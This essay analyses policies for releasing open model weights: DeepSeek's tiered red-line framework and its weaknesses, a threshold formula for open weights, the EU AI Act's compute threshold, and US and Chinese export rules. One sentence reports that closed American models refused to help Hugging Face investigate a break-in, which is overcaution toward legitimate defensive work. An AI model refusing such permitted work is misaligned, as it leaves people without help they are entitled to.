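This follows the logic of marginal risk, and it is often sensible. But two models with similar scores can differ greatly in how easy they are to run. If the rival's model needs 64 expensive chips and DeepSeek's runs on a laptop, publishing DeepSeek's gives the ability to many people who could not have run the rival's. Comparing test scores would not reveal this, and it could matter more than the difference between 72 and 75.

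The upper threshold has a worse problem. Suppose a closed developer releases a hosted model that scores 90 for hacking. The frontier rises from 80 to 90, and DeepSeek's improved model, at 82, drops from L3 to L2. Yet the strongest downloadable model still scores 65. Attackers have gained access only to a hosted model with filters and account bans, but DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin before publishing its model.

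A company that stays slightly behind its rivals might never reach L3. If the frontier score rises from 80 to 90 to 100 over a year, and DeepSeek's models score 78, 88 and 98 at the same dates, all three are L2, even though the last is far above the 80 that would have made it L3 at the beginning. Open models have been in roughly this position. Epoch AI found them about four months behind closed ones on average in early 2026. However, because DeepSeek sets tiers by area, a model that trails overall could still reach L3 in one area.

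DeepSeek has some protection against this drift. Every L2 model needs a red-line analysis, and red lines are defined by outcomes, not by how a model compares with others. The company also promises to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which could provide the running total that critics of marginal risk want. But L1 models don't need a red-line analysis, so if a careless rival publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without checking whether it crosses the line too.

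Companies can also change their red lines. DeepSeek describes its rules as a precaution until regulation settles, and intends to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*. Some revision is necessary because the field changes quickly, but a limit gives weak protection if the company can revise it just before a release.

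CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging the risk from Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A developer could apply the same principle by always analysing the red lines once a model reaches a fixed score, whatever rivals have published. The developer might still publish a model above that score if the ability was already public and the new model was no easier to use, but it would have to give that reason each time instead of letting the tier fall automatically.

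### Who checks the decision

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members may have spent months building the product whose release they are judging. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 观察者网 asks what the company will do when safety conflicts with its commercial interests, which the committee's composition doesn't determine.

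The safety margin at L3 only has to be documented internally, but DeepSeek promises a model card with each release that summarises the test results and gives the reasons for its decision. Outsiders could use the card to criticise a model DeepSeek has published. They would learn much less about a model it had kept back, or about how close the decision was.

DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its model V4-Pro-0813 from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. Concordia AI had also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so its assessment is a better check on whether DeepSeek follows the framework than on whether the framework is good.

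Even so, this is a clear improvement on common practice. Actualno reports that SemiAnalysis, a research company, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 3.6% of them (about 31 models).

### What other developers do

Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model but has kept publishing those of smaller models. TechNode listed a new open release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December.

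Tencent and Moonshot AI instead changed the models they released. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its model Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The founder of the safety company Fangcun AI calls removing offensive material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says no method can eliminate the risk (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

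Chinese developers have reportedly improved their models' defensive skills while reducing the offensive ones. This approach warrants caution because the two sets of skills overlap heavily. To measure how much offensive skill was removed, outsiders would have to fine-tune the published models on hacking tasks and test them again.

The leading American developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model could help someone do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares policies from twelve companies, most of them American. Common thresholds concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy itself without human help, and automate AI research. Developers test whether a model is approaching one of these thresholds and add protections if it is. OpenAI, for example, built worst-case versions of gpt-oss and checked whether they reached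 its "High" level.

A threshold of this kind doesn't change merely because a rival has published something, although GovAI found that some policies let a company relax its protections when a competitor does. But it is harder to apply than DeepSeek's comparison, because testers can compare two models' scores on the same questions more easily than they can determine whether a model would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. DeepSeek's tiers are a practical way to decide which models need close examination, while the American thresholds are closer to what testers should then try to find out.

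Developers that never publish their best weights still have to decide when to train a model and who may use it. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to have more time to work on safeguards. For such a company, whether outsiders obtain the weights depends on how securely it stores them rather than on a decision to publish.

### An earlier threshold for open weights

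The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI in November 2026 is a companion to the general framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. Tse and colleagues found that many of the general framework's protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. They propose replacements where that assumption fails. Their framework covers only open models close to the frontier in a dangerous area, to avoid burdening the thousands of people who publish smaller ones.

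They adopt the general framework's red lines and also its yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer should strengthen its protections. For open weights, they argue, the tests should trigger action earlier, because the developer will have so little control afterwards. The argument can be put as a formula:

Expected harm = harm without safeguards × (1 − share that safeguards prevent)

Suppose a developer tolerates up to 20 units of expected harm a year, and its hosted safeguards prevent 80% of the harm a model would otherwise cause. It can host a model that would cause up to 100 units without safeguards. If none of those safeguards survive publication, it can publish only a model that would cause at most 20 units. If the harm doubles with every 10 points on a test, the test-score limit for open weights has to be about 23 points lower than the limit for hosting.

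This gap depends on how well the hosted safeguards work. If they prevent only 30% of the harm, the two limits should be just 5 points apart. A developer with weak filters therefore can't justify a generous limit for hosting simply because it controls the servers.

Tse and colleagues also consider societal resilience, or how well people can prevent the harm or recover from it. DeepSeek's analysis, as 观察者网 describes it, covers only the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability. Resilience matters because the same model is less dangerous in a country whose hospitals install security patches within days. But a developer can't restrict published weights to places with good defences, so it would have to judge resilience by the places with weak ones or accept the harm there.

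### The European Union's limit

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike these company policies. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the documentation duties if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, but it must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

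The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether it hosts the model or publishes it. The developer can dispute the presumption, and regulators can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

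By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't calculate whether it did. K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to get a separate agreement, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate permission for particular commercial uses.

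A threshold based on computing power doesn't change when a rival publishes a model, and a developer can calculate before training whether its model will cross it. But it is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained on another model's answers may need much less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and a large model may be quite harmless if its developer has filtered the data well. Better training methods will also let developers build more capable models below the threshold each year.

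The Act does not forbid publishing weights. Developers can show they meet its duties on systemic risk by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists almost the same four areas of risk as DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek may therefore have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A company can obey such an order for a hosted model, but not for copies that other people have already downloaded. For open models, the Act's duties therefore have most of their effect before publication.

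### American law and the argument over Chinese models

In July 2024, an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. In January 2025, the department issued an export rule for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has already published, so the government may have more power over a company that hosts its model than over one that has published the weights. In June 2026, for example, the government could stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the servers.

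California's Senate Bill 53, which METR includes in its comparison, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. These companies must therefore state how they decide, but they still choose the channel themselves.

The American dispute now centres on Chinese models. CNAS warns that the Chinese government could use AI systems directly, and that its influence could also spread as people abroad adopt cheap open-weight models. Foreign businesses might come to depend on these models and absorb their political bias and security weaknesses, even if the Chinese government doesn't plan it.

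Some of these concerns apply even when an American company runs the model on its own machines. This keeps its prompts away from China but does not remove a bias from the weights or a weakness that makes the model write unsafe code. The company can test for such problems but may miss one that someone deliberately hid. That is a good reason to keep an untested foreign model out of military systems or a power grid.

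It is a much weaker reason for banning the models everywhere. A ban would stop American hosts and law-abiding businesses from using DeepSeek's models, but a hacker in another country could keep using them. It would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed American models refused to help. Amodei also opposes a ban, although his company would gain from one. Restricting what government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure may buy would address the most serious risks, and officials could enforce the restriction through contracts and inspections.

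### The free-speech objection

Americans who oppose controls on publishing weights can also appeal to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, and programmers argued that the restrictions stopped them from publishing their ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas.

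Weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers can read code but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A court might therefore treat a file of weights more like a machine than an essay. Still, researchers do publish weights so that others can check their claims, and a paper about a model's inner workings is less useful without the weights.

Governments could still regulate some things even if courts accepted this argument. The court in *Junger* also accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, rather than the ideas in it. A narrow rule, such as a required test before publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, would probably be easier to defend than a ban on every model from one country. Rules for companies that sell hosted access should be easier still to defend, because they regulate a service and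 leave people free to publish.

### China's draft export rules

China's draft export rules could affect open models more than anything now under discussion in Washington, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading ones. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. The ministry would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The additions were still a proposal in mid-November.

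The bans would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Exporters would also need permission for the core technology of certain large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, these models are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. "Important data" is a broad legal category for information that might endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked.

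Each measure has a weakness. The size limit covers Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but a developer could stay under it with a very capable model of 1.9 trillion. The ranking is another threshold that moves with rivals' releases. A smaller model in tenth place would need permission only until a better model pushed it into eleventh. This could work like a delayed release, with the delay depending on how quickly competitors improve.

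It is unclear how the rules would apply to a new open release. The draft excludes open-source technology already in the public domain, but weights aren't in the public domain until somebody publishes them. The ministry promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. This suggests the ministry wants to know about open releases and be able to stop a few, without ending them all.

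Hosting a model abroad could also count as an export. Under the draft, Z.AI would be exporting technology if it offered a covered model through an American cloud company, but it might get an automatic licence if it ran the model on servers it owned abroad. The government would make foreign hosting easiest where the Chinese company keeps the most control.

One part of the plan has been in force since 16 October. It requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including when they license a technology to someone abroad. A public licence that lets anyone in the world use a model might count as an export, although ChinaTalk notes that the definition is less clear for a model than for a physical good such as metal.

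The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks by criminals and other malicious users, but it probably has other motives. An analyst at TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. Chinese officials also worry that the United States could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

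These plans make it hard to tell why Chinese developers have become more cautious. Officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI by July, before the recent decisions to withhold weights or reduce models' hacking skills. A company might take either step because it fears how attackers would use its model or because it expects the government to require it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have predicted a forced retreat from openness since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, but open releases have continued.

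### What a rule can reach once copies exist

A regulator that wants to act after a developer publishes a model's weights has very little time. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running the day after Moonshot AI released the weights. Once another company is running the model, the regulator has to work through businesses other than the developer, each of which can affect only some users.

| Who has to follow the rule | What the rule could require | Whom it would miss |
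|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests, filtered training data or a delay before publication | Everyone who already has a copy, and developers in other countries |
| Websites that distribute weights | Removing dangerous altered versions and checking who downloads others | People who share files privately or use foreign websites |
| Companies that host the model | Filters, logs and account bans | People who run their own copy |
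| Cloud providers that rent out chips | Identity checks for customers who rent many chips | People who own the hardware or use small models |
| Businesses and public bodies | Adding safeguards, or not using the model | Criminals |

Checks by cloud providers are useful only for the largest models. A provider could reasonably ask who is renting the 64 chips that K3 needs to run well, and why. The same check would not affect someone running OpenAI's smaller open model on a laptop. Attackers can also avoid the check by renting in another country or using a stolen account, as the intruder in Sysdig's case did.

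Websites could do more about casual misuse, for example by removing image generators fine-tuned to depict a particular woman. This would make the files harder to find, even if copies survived elsewhere. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting certain uses.

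Rules for hosts and websites mostly affect opportunists, as trained refusals do. The rules could therefore prevent a much larger share of the harm from sexual images and ordinary fraud than of the harm from attacks by skilled groups.

A government can also try to punish misuse, whichever model the offender used. This avoids burdening honest users, but the police have to find the offender first, and nobody logs the use of a private copy. Rules that apply before publication are therefore the only ones that could reliably keep a very dangerous ability from skilled attackers, and they work only if developers in other countries follow similar rules.

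### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, so decisions in Beijing and Washington determine which models their people can use. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that Chinese government support had played a substantial role in the success of the country's open models, but that this support was not guaranteed to continue. Outlook India reports that industry observers warned in July that Chinese export limits could severely reduce the world's supply of affordable AI.

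A government in Kenya or Brazil, for example, might reasonably welcome a rule that kept help with biological weapons off the internet, since an epidemic would reach its people too. It has less reason to welcome a rule that gives two foreign governments the newest models and leaves everyone else with old ones. It also has to trust the foreign developers that the danger is real if its own universities and regulators can't examine the restricted models.

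A new export restriction would affect users less if they had already downloaded the model. But a hospital that runs its own copy of Kimi K3 would need people who can maintain it, and could not count on corrections from the developer, Moonshot AI. If someone discovered a serious flaw, Moonshot AI might need an export licence before it could send the hospital a repaired version.
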